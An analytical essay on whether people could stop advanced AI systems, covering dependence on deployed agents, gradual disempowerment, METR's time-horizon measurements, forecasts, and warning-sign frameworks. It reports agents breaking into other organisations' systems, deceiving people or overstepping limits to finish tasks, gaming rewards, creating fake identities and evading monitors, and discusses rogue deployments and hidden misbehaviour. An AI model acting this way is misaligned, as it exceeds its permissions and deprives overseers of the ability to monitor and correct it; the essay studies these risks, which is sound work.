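The calculation assumes that she weighs both kinds of mistake fairly. But employees will know who made their wages late, while nobody can show her the contracts that a timely stop saved. A manager who expects blame for a false alarm but little credit for a correct one will probably wait too long.

Firms and governments can reduce both *C* and *H* beforehand. Perez proposes delaying some irreversible actions to give people time to intervene, for example by holding a bank transfer before it settles or keeping deleted files recoverable. Hospitals, banks and utilities would also have a duty to provide a minimum service without AI, enough to sort patients by urgency, authorise payments or keep water flowing. Emergency orders would expire after a short period unless officials showed that the orders were still necessary. If a wrongful stop does less damage,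 people can justify acting on weaker evidence.

### How willingness to stop erodes

Dependence usually grows through decisions that make sense at the time. The accounting firm lets its agent send invoices because it handled the files well, and then doesn't replace the clerk who used to send them. Nobody at the firm decides to make the agent impossible to stop. In its coverage of the Kill Switch Act, TechRepublic raised the concern that businesses' operations could suffer if the government ordered a model off. The withdrawal of Fable 5 lasted more than two weeks, long enough for a business that relied on it to miss a payroll.

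Users may also object, even if they have alternatives. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed its predecessor, GPT-4o, from the ChatGPT menu. Many users protested, some because they had built their work around the older model and others because they had become attached to its manner. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring it back for paying subscribers, and the company soon did. The episode shows how quickly customers can reverse a withdrawal without any help from the model, though it does not show that OpenAI would have given way in an emergency, because the removal was not a safety measure. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when by its own count only about one user in a thousand still chose it each day. Waiting for users to move on made the withdrawal easier, but waiting is no use when a system is doing harm.

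Competition gives companies another reason to hesitate. A company that stops alone loses customers to its rivals, and may not make anyone safer if they continue. Perez notes that the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy on dangerous capabilities commits the company to delaying development as needed in only two of its three scenarios for what competitors might do. That month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies called for an international capacity to slow the automation of AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that companies agree on shared checkpoints, and the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI backed the idea the same day. Such agreements would make it easier for a company to pause without falling behind, provided each could check that the others had paused too.

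Companies sometimes pause work on their own. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had undone part of a model's training in February after finding that the model was gaming its rewards. OpenAI paused some internal uses of its Astra model in August because it could not rule out that the model had reached a critical level of hacking skill, although development continued under tighter security. Competition therefore does not prevent every stop, but both models were unreleased, so neither company had to take a product away from paying customers.

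People may also lose the skills they would need to manage without a system. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to find growths that can turn into cancer. The doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 per cent of examinations before the system arrived, and in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without AI afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the fall. If the fall does reflect lost skill, switching the system off would leave patients worse off than if the doctors had never used it, at least until the doctors had practised again.

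Organisations can lose such knowledge too. An airline employs engineers who understand its aircraft and can challenge the manufacturer. Perez points out that organisations using AI cannot similarly inspect the models they depend on. A hospital may notice that its system is making mistakes and still have to ask the company that sells it whether the mistakes are serious enough to justify a stop.

### Gradual disempowerment

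In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues apply this reasoning to whole societies. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people's interests partly because they needed people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does more of this work, institutions need people less and have less reason to respond to them. Institutions that keep humans in their old roles may fall behind competitors that replace them with AI.

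People would still have votes and money, but Kulveit and colleagues expect these to become less effective too. Someone whose work has lost its value has less to spend and cannot threaten to strike. Companies that have grown rich through AI can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to correct the economy through politics. Chin and colleagues quote the argument's worst case, in which people end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". This could happen without any AI system resisting being switched off or seizing power. At each stage, the people who could stop the process have good reasons not to, and later they may lack the influence to stop it.

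Wiener warned in 1964 that people might hand over decisions through intellectual laziness. Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on competition, which could lead even careful people to hand them over. A company director who understands the danger may still automate because a rival will otherwise undercut the company's prices.

Some historical evidence supports the claim that rulers respond less to people they do not need. Governments that live on oil revenue instead of taxes have often been less accountable to their citizens. Norway, however, remained a democracy after it became rich in oil because it already had strong institutions. The effect of oil wealth therefore depends partly on the institutions a country has beforehand, and the same may be true of AI.

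In a public comment on the paper, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research doubted that this failure was plausible if developers could make each AI system follow its designers' intentions at little extra cost. On this view, people could ask trustworthy AI advisers whether they were losing influence and what to do about it. Greenblatt was more worried that a few people would use AI to take power from everyone else, which would call for different safeguards.

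This is a strong objection to any version of the argument in which people gradually become powerless without noticing, but it is less convincing where they notice and cannot act alone. A worker's adviser might correctly predict that automation will weaken all workers and still advise this one to use the new tools to avoid losing the job. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether AI would help people reach and enforce agreements with one another as much as it helps them compete.

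A broader objection, which Chin and colleagues attribute to Lee (2021), is that people cannot lose control because they never had it. Nobody controls the world economy today, and most people have little influence over their own government. But Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires only that institutions currently respond to people to some degree, and that this responsiveness could diminish.

The argument is hard to test because the effects it predicts would be slow and have many other causes. Falling wages or lower voter turnout might have nothing to do with AI. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing ways to measure how much influence people are losing, limit AI's influence and strengthen people's. Dependence is easier to measure in a single organisation. If the accounting firm ran its payroll by hand for one month each year, it would learn what a stop would cost and whether anyone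 still knew how to do the work.

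## How near such systems are

That exercise would be more urgent for the accounting firm if a system that nobody can stop were one year away instead of thirty. Nobody can say when such a system might exist, but researchers can work out what it would need and test how much of that already exists.

### Abilities, tendencies and settings

To become unstoppable, a system would need the ability to keep people from stopping it, a tendency to use that ability, and an environment that allows it to do so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists abilities that experts think would matter, including carrying out long plans, deceiving people, recognising tests, evading monitors, persuading people to help, and copying itself to other machines. A system would have to combine several of these over a long period while people were trying to stop it, so high scores on separate tests are not enough to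 show that it could.

Someone could instruct a system to avoid being stopped, or training could create that tendency by accident. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. It had learned a goal that fitted its training but was not the one the researchers wanted.

The setting includes how important the surrounding systems are, what the agent can reach, and what it has permission to do. An agent with internet access and a company credit card is in a more dangerous setting than one that can only read a single folder.

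These conditions change at different speeds. The office manager can change the agent's permissions in a minute by giving it an administrator's password. New abilities usually arrive with new models, every few months, and a tendency may appear without anyone noticing. A system that lacked only the permissions would be near, because one careless customer could supply them. Abilities are the most useful guide to how near a system is, since they take developers the longest to build and researchers can at least partly measure them.

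### Why distance matters for preparation

Suppose a safeguard takes *L* years to prepare, and in each year there is a chance *p* that a system needing it will arrive. The chance that the safeguard comes too late is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*

If people wait two years before starting, the exponent becomes *L* + 2. The table shows the results for a safeguard that takes three years. The chances are only examples.

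| Yearly chance of arrival | Too late if work starts now | Too late if work starts in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 5% |
| 10% | 27% | 41% |
| 5%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% in successive years | 32% | 71% |

If the chance is 10 per cent a year, waiting adds 14 percentage points to the chance of being late. At 1 per cent a year it adds only two, so waiting adds little risk for someone who thinks the system is that unlikely, unless the harm would be enormous. In the last row, the chance in the first year is lower than in the row above, but waiting adds far more to the chance of being late because the yearly chance rises during the delay.

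Whether a system counts as near depends on how long the safeguard takes to put in place. If the system is five years away, a firm that only has to revoke a password has plenty of time, but a scheme to put licence checks in AI chips would come too late if it took six years.

The main argument for waiting is that early work may suit the wrong kind of system. Much of the corrigibility research of the 2010s assumed a machine that maximises an explicit score. Developers later built language models instead, and in Google DeepMind's experiment a clearly worded instruction was enough to make them accept shutdown. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the difficulty for policymakers is preparing for a risk whose "likelihood, nature, and timing remains unusually ...".

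By the same arithmetic, this objection is strong if the system is improbable but fairly weak otherwise. Suppose work that does not fit the system is useless. At a yearly chance of 10 per cent, starting now is still better if early work is at least 81 per cent as likely to fit as work started two years later (0.9 × 0.9). At 1 per cent, it would have to be at least 98 per cent as likely. The objection also assumes that people must choose between the two dates, but they can start now and revise the work as they learn more. Some preparations, such as backups and separate accounts for agents, would help with almost any system.

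### What expert reviews have concluded

The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 concluded that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that would enable a loss of control. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union nominated its advisory panel. It is the closest thing to an official consensus, although it records wide disagreement. Some experts think human extinction is plausible, while others think AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

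The experts gave several reasons for their judgement. Agents consistently failed at longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. They could not pass the identity checks needed to rent computers. When models misbehaved in laboratories, they usually failed in basic ways or were caught by researchers.

Some of these reasons are weaker now. Later models have copied themselves onto prepared servers in experiments, and in July agents from OpenAI's tests worked around one obstacle after another for days. But no public experiment or incident has shown a system surviving a determined effort to remove it, so the experts' conclusion may still be right.

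*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) evaluates the evidence from 19 studies of eight properties, such as deception and self-preservation. For each study, three reviewers judged whether the test measured the intended property, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. They settled disagreements by majority vote.

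The reviewers rated loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence, not a probability. Six of the eight properties received the same rating. The reviewers rated the evidence on self-copying only "speculative" because the two available studies conflicted. They rated situational awareness, which includes a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, "weakly implausible".

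That last rating seems to contradict the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which states that models now regularly identify test prompts as tests. The findings differ partly because researchers measured different things. In some of the reviewed tests, models answer questions about themselves, and they may answer correctly because they memorised the facts in training. A model can also recognise an artificial test without knowing much about itself.

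No study in the review scored highly on whether its results would hold in real use. This may never change for the most dangerous properties, because a fully realistic test of whether a system can escape would risk letting it escape. A study's weak rating is therefore poor evidence that the system it tested is safe. The review covers models only up to the middle of 2025, so it is a better guide to the quality of the research than to the systems in use when the review was published.

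### METR's assessment of four companies

Outside researchers usually test models that companies have already released, though the companies often use stronger ones internally. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. The companies also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI and how fast it was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each on which confidential facts could be published, and then wrote the public report.

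METR examined whether agents inside these companies could start a rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, which correspond closely to abilities, tendency and setting. The table draws on the summary of findings in METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

| | What METR examined | What it found |
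|---|---|---|
| Means | Six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' own use of agents | Agents completed software projects that take experts days or weeks if progress was cheap to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating opponents. |
| Motive | Reported incidents, cheating in tests and the incentives that training creates | Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped limits to finish, or to seem to finish. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no egregious attempt to gain lasting power. |
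| Opportunity | The models' design, their performance without written reasoning and the companies' monitoring | The best models needed written reasoning for hard tasks, so monitors could probably read what they were planning. Monitoring caught many harmful actions but varied in quality. |

In one of the benchmarks, MirrorCode, an agent must recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents completed versions that would take a person weeks. METR gave little weight to staged demonstrations of bad motives, such as the blackmail scenario, and relied more on what agents had done during real work and ordinary tests.

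METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. People might have been slow to notice a rogue deployment, but an order to end it would probably have worked. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

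The companies had considerable influence over the process. Any of them could have withdrawn without public notice before approving its confidential information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and left. They could also redact private facts, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR dropped some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central, partly to preserve its relationships with the companies. However, none of the companies had the right to approve the public report. The report is therefore a better source for its overall verdict than for how the four companies compare.

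The attack by OpenAI's agents in July supports both parts of that conclusion. OpenAI had started the agents itself, so they were not quite a rogue deployment, but it did not know what they were doing. They coordinated for weeks while nobody investigated closely. Once OpenAI did, it stopped nearly all of them within days.

METR tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026. On 5 December, its front page featured no second report on the four companies, though it did not feature the first one either. The nearest equivalent is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It covers only that company and assesses how much AI is speeding up research there, not whether agents could survive a shutdown. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the material could help other developers move faster.

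On the same day, METR published a review of part of Anthropic's August risk report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The evaluators agree that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but they think it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. The report's section on misalignment is more relevant to whether such systems can be stopped. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's own report to work from when they assessed that section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but asked only for small changes.

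### Measuring the length of tasks

The time horizon, also from METR, is the most widely quoted measure of what agents can do. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers pay skilled people to complete more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and record how long each task takes. They then give the same tasks to an agent. The agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it is expected to succeed half the time.

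To find this length, the researchers fit a curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. It can be written as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the agent's time horizon, and *b* controls how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 12 hours and *b* is 1, the agent succeeds on 80 per cent of three-hour tasks, 50 per cent of 12-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 48-hour tasks.

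The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long it can run without supervision. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person does. An agent with a one-hour horizon can also keep running and deleting files all night.

From 2019 to 2025 the best horizon doubled about every seven months, and since 2024 it has grown faster. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours, and less than three months later Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. The 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

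The interval is so wide because the test had too few tasks that were hard enough for Opus 4.6. It had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. If an agent can do almost everything in a test, researchers cannot tell where it would start to fail. METR warned in May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

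The long tasks are also the least well measured. When METR (2026) enlarged the test in January, it had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and estimated the rest. In a research note that March, METR (2026) suggested that correcting for errors in task lengths could lower the best models' horizons by about 30 per cent, though anything from no change to a 60 per cent reduction was possible.

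The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more dependable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves the growth rate unchanged. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which the public data cannot rule out.

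Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progress from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling time can hide periods when progress was easier or harder than it looked.

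METR released a new version of the test on 20 November 2026, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in its full title that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress was still exponential on tasks where a computer could check the answer. Models did worse where success was a matter of judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but they rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing them, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

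A computer can easily check whether an agent has broken into a server, so developers can train models on this kind of task at scale. It is much harder to check whether an agent has stayed hidden from people looking for it, or has correctly predicted what they will do next. Agents may therefore become able to spread well before they can stay hidden. The findings from the four companies and the July attack both fit this pattern.

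An agent that often fails can still be dangerous if it can try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 20 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 89 per cent. But on average eight of the ten would fail, and each failure gives defenders an opportunity to notice the agent.

Cotra suggests that time horizons may stop being meaningful for very long tasks. People usually divide a year's work into smaller pieces and share them out. If agents could do the same, those able to handle tasks of about 80 hours might make progress on projects of any size. Cotra thinks this would probably not work fully, because dividing a large project well is itself a long task. But if it worked even fairly well, a group of agents could carry out a plan far longer than any one agent's time horizon.

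### Forecasts and their grounds

The best-known forecasts are about related events, such as AI replacing human researchers, rather than when people will be unable to stop an AI system. Once AI can replace researchers, it might soon gain the other abilities it would need to prevent people from stopping it.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during that year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote that they all now thought this milestone would probably come in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. They defined the milestone as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. Before the update, even the member who expected it soonest gave it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. They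 also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues' main new evidence was METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times, which meant that actual progress was five months ahead of their scenario.

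Applying the same share to METR's whole range gives about 1.2 to 2.4 times. The lower figure would be a modest improvement in productivity, while the upper one would mean that AI was already doing much of the work. So a forecast for the whole field depends heavily on one company, a wide range of estimates and evidence that outsiders cannot see.

The group's earlier forecasts also changed quickly, in both directions. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65 per cent of the pace they had predicted, and they later raised this figure to about 75 per cent. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, mainly because time horizons were doubling faster than they had assumed.

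By August the forecasters had doubts about relying on time horizons. They conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) that nobody knew what horizon, if any, would amount to full automation. They now preferred to track how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies, by estimating how quickly the extra speed doubles. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the extra speed is 0.5, and successive doublings would make them 2, 3 and 5 times as fast. This measure is closer to what the forecasters want to know, but small errors in the doubling time can still shift the forecast date by years.

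*New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned on 12 September that, without more work on safeguards, large groups of agents could become capable of seizing control of the internet within six to twelve months, or between March and September 2027. For this to happen, agents would have to gain, within about 18 months of METR's first assessment, the robustness that METR had found missing. Amodei had private information about Anthropic's models, but his warning was conditional and was also an argument for the slower pace he was proposing. Veiga found no widely accepted estimate of when such a catastrophe might happen or how likely it is.

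Forecasts can also be too cautious. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80 per cent chance that it would be under 40 hours. After Opus 4.6 came out in February, Cotra called this forecast much too conservative and guessed that the figure would be over 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it.

Cotra also helped to investigate the July attack. The attack is strong evidence of what agents can do in a permissive setting, but much weaker evidence that they aim to stay free of human control, because they were mainly trying to fool an automatic scorer. An agent that aims for a high score has no reason to keep running after it gets one, though it can do a lot of damage before then.

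Among the sceptics, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the forecasts with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about work inside the companies. Extrapolating from benchmark scores suggests that on 1 September the best models could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80 per cent reliability. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the length OpenAI found in real work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the length Google found (about 9 minutes). When Naam compared estimates for the same models, the ratios fell to 33 and 41.

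Naam's figures are good evidence that benchmarks exaggerate how well agents handle messy work. They are weaker evidence that agents could not escape, because a rogue deployment does not need to do office work with 80 per cent reliability, and models are unusually good at breaking into computers. Naam also acknowledges that the comparison uses little data from Anthropic, which some critics think may be well ahead. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, quoted by Newsroom America, was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks and said that much more work was needed to understand them.

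Moody (2026), another sceptic, argues in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* that calling agents rogue treats them as people and obscures more important issues. Moody still takes the incidents seriously, including one in which OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board, and one in which agents that the UK AI Security Institute was testing created fake human identities. The objection is a fair criticism of headlines about machines rebelling, but it doesn't apply to METR's definition of a rogue deployment, which depends only on whether people know about the agents and have permitted them.

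The sceptics and the forecasters mostly agree that agents are improving fast at work that a computer can check. They disagree about how soon this progress will extend to judgement, secrecy and long real-world projects. Those abilities would turn the small, fragile deployments of early 2026 into ones that people could not shut down. Current evidence does not settle the question, and a safeguard that takes three years to build would come too late if the forecasters are right.

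### Warning signs

Intelligence agencies often have to watch for an attack without knowing when or whether it will come. They list in advance what they would expect to see and then look for it. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, apply this method to AI. They propose seven indicators:

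- scheming, or secretly pursuing goals that people did not intend
- manipulating users or operators
- deception
- acting to avoid shutdown, correction or replacement
- acquiring resources without permission
- competently pursuing the wrong goal in new situations
- gradual loss of good behaviour after release

They distinguish an indicator, something that might happen, from an indication, documented evidence that it has happened. By February 2026 they had found indications of all seven indicators. They use these indications to set a warning level.

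| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same indicator |
| 3 | Multiple incidents in real use, with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
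| 5 | Control has fundamentally failed, corrections do not work, and there is harm on a large scale |

The events of summer 2026 are hard to place on this scale. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in July that their agents had broken into other organisations, and Veiga reports that Meta disclosed a similar case in August. This consistent pattern suggests level 3. The attack on Hugging Face also involved deception, unauthorised resources and real harm, which are features of level 4. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents were taking part in tests, which would suggest level 1, but the scale assumes that tests are contained, and these were not.

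Another weakness is that by level 5, the top of the scale, the harm can no longer be prevented, so an official who waited for certainty would act too late. The scale is more useful if governments and companies decide beforehand what they will do at levels 2 and 3, while a stop would still work.

In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to turn such signs into a number. They score a model on misaligned motive, harmful capability and ability to evade monitoring, using 29 tests of 13 narrower traits. They multiply the three scores because a system is dangerous only if it has all three. If each score ran from 0 to 1, a highly capable model with bad motives but little ability to evade monitoring might get 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.064. A model that scored 0.4 on all three would get the same total. Averaging the scores would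 rate the first model as considerably more dangerous.

To check whether the score predicts failure, the researchers tested 13 models in 400 simulated cases in contained environments. A case counted as a failure if the agent achieved a harmful aim and an AI monitor missed it. The correlation between a model's score and its average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect correlation. For individual models in individual scenarios, it was 0.57. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but Gemini failed more often because it was better at evading the monitor.

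The result is promising but preliminary. The correlation of 0.84 comes from only 13 models, so the true value could plausibly be from about 0.54 to 0.95. Five of the models belong to the Qwen family and may resemble one another. The researchers also built the scenarios from the same traits that make up the score, so some agreement was to be expected. The score has not yet been tested on a real incident, and the models it covers are older than those involved in the July attack.

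All these methods depend on dangerous systems showing visible signs. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has argued that more capable systems may show fewer. A system that can foresee how people would react to misbehaviour has a reason to behave well until misbehaviour is likely to succeed. For example, people might catch half of the 100 times one generation of agents oversteps its limits, but only 5 per cent of the 400 times the next generation does. Reported incidents would then fall from 50 to 20, although misbehaviour had quadrupled.

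Carlsmith's argument applies only to systems that plan well ahead and have goals that outlast their current task. OpenAI's agents in July showed little sign of this, and many wrote openly about what they were doing. A few months earlier, METR had found that stealth was one of the agents' weaknesses. Incidents are still a fairly good guide to what such agents are doing. They would become a worse guide as models got better at recognising tests and solving problems without written reasoning, and researchers have already observed both. A year with few incidents would then be reassuring only if tests also showed that agents were still bad at hiding.

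## The arguments for dealing with present harms first

Many researchers and campaigners think the harms AI is already causing should come first. These include fraud, discrimination, deepfakes and unsafe advice, and most of the incidents Perez studied are of this kind. Research on how well agents hide takes time and money that people could spend on reducing these harms. Arguments for this priority usually combine a factual claim with a judgement about what matters most, so new evidence can weaken them but cannot settle the question alone.

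### The danger is too remote

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, gave the best-known version in a 2015 interview, Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*. Ng said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He said either might become a serious problem in hundreds or thousands of years, when the people facing it would know far more about it. Fortune (2016) reports that he repeated the comparison at a conference the next year and added that he did not object to committees studying the question but did not want to be on one.

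Stuart Russell replied that the comparison leaves out what people are already doing. Companies are spending huge sums to make AI more capable, while nobody is moving billions of people to Mars. He thought a closer parallel would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without working out what they would breathe.

*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) describes a similar exchange in which Russell also took part. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni had used a survey of experts to argue that superhuman AI was not close, and that Nick Bostrom was therefore wrong to see it as a threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe and Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not assume it was close. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement between Etzioni and Bostrom was about how important and feasible it was to work on the danger now.

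Ng's factual claim is weaker now than when he made it. In 2026 agents broke into other companies' systems against their developers' wishes, and the forecasts now in dispute are mostly about years or decades. Nobody has shown that a system people cannot stop is near, but "hundreds of years" is no longer a safe assumption. In 2017 Ng also gave the reason that he saw no clear path to sentient AI (Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017)). Sentience has little bearing on whether people can stop a system. The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed a task and a network connection, whether or not they were sentient.

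Ng's argument relies on the value judgement that people today owe more to those in trouble now than to those who may be in trouble much later. Many people accept this when the gap is centuries. The judgement matters much less if the gap is ten years, because most of the people at risk are already alive.

### Nothing useful can be done yet

Ng also said that the problem was so far away that he did not know how to work on it productively. This is a separate argument, since a danger can be close and still be impossible to prepare for. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar argument from history in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They write that at the start of the Industrial Revolution, it would have been useful to think about what an industrial world might look like, but futile to try to predict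 electricity or computers. They therefore decline to plan for anything beyond the next stage of AI.

Some early work on stopping AI missed its target, including the corrigibility research on score-maximising machines, but other early work did not. In April and June 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology ran exercises in which participants talked through a loss of control at a leading AI company. The institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that the exercises showed monitoring and response lagging well behind what models could do. A year later, OpenAI took nine days from the break-in at Hugging Face to identify its own agents as the source.

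*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) also concludes that control methods known before the attack would have prevented it. So people could do useful work in advance, and had done some of it. But the exercises did not get the weakness fixed at OpenAI, which counts against the view that more research is enough.

The argument is stronger for systems much more capable than today's, because engineers cannot test a method of detecting hidden agents against an agent that hides better than any they have. People then have to decide how much work they are willing to waste to get the part that turns out to fit those systems. AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, thinks they should accept a good deal of waste. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, lists six claims it rejects, including the claim that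 people should not prepare for risks that are not immediate enough.

### Present harms are certain, and their victims have names

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 2,000 people signed it within days. The letter cited *Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, whose authors objected to the letter almost at once.

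Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, complained that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way. They listed worker exploitation, the taking of other people's data, the rapid spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power. They said those harmed included workers with post-traumatic stress from filtering models' output, and artists whose work companies had taken for profit. They wanted laws requiring companies to document their training data and making them accountable for their products' output. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

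Nature's editorial that June, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, made a similar argument, as did the Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future*, which describes the long-term risks as "imagined".

The argument for dealing with present harms first is partly about fairness. A tenant rejected by a faulty program can show how it harmed her, and someone owes her a remedy. Nobody can name the victims of a future runaway system, or prove that there will be any. The people AI already harms also tend to have little money or influence, which strengthens the case for helping them first.

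Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, reply with the risk-management rule that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Hospitals give heart tests to many healthy people with mild chest pain because sending one seriously ill patient home is so much worse than a wasted test. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Price and Connelly suggest commercial aviation, with about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the whole species. They argue that *Nature* had nothing like the evidence needed to show that the risk was so low.

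Their limit is hard to apply because nothing in AI clearly corresponds to a flight. If one year of AI development counts as a flight, the limit is extremely strict. If one run of an agent counts, and there are ten million runs a day, the limit would allow a catastrophe every day. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, raises a deeper problem. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes and no precise model of them, so estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. This weakens any attempt to calculate how much to spend. It doesn't support *Nature*'s argument, though, because people who can't estimate a risk can't justify dismissing it.

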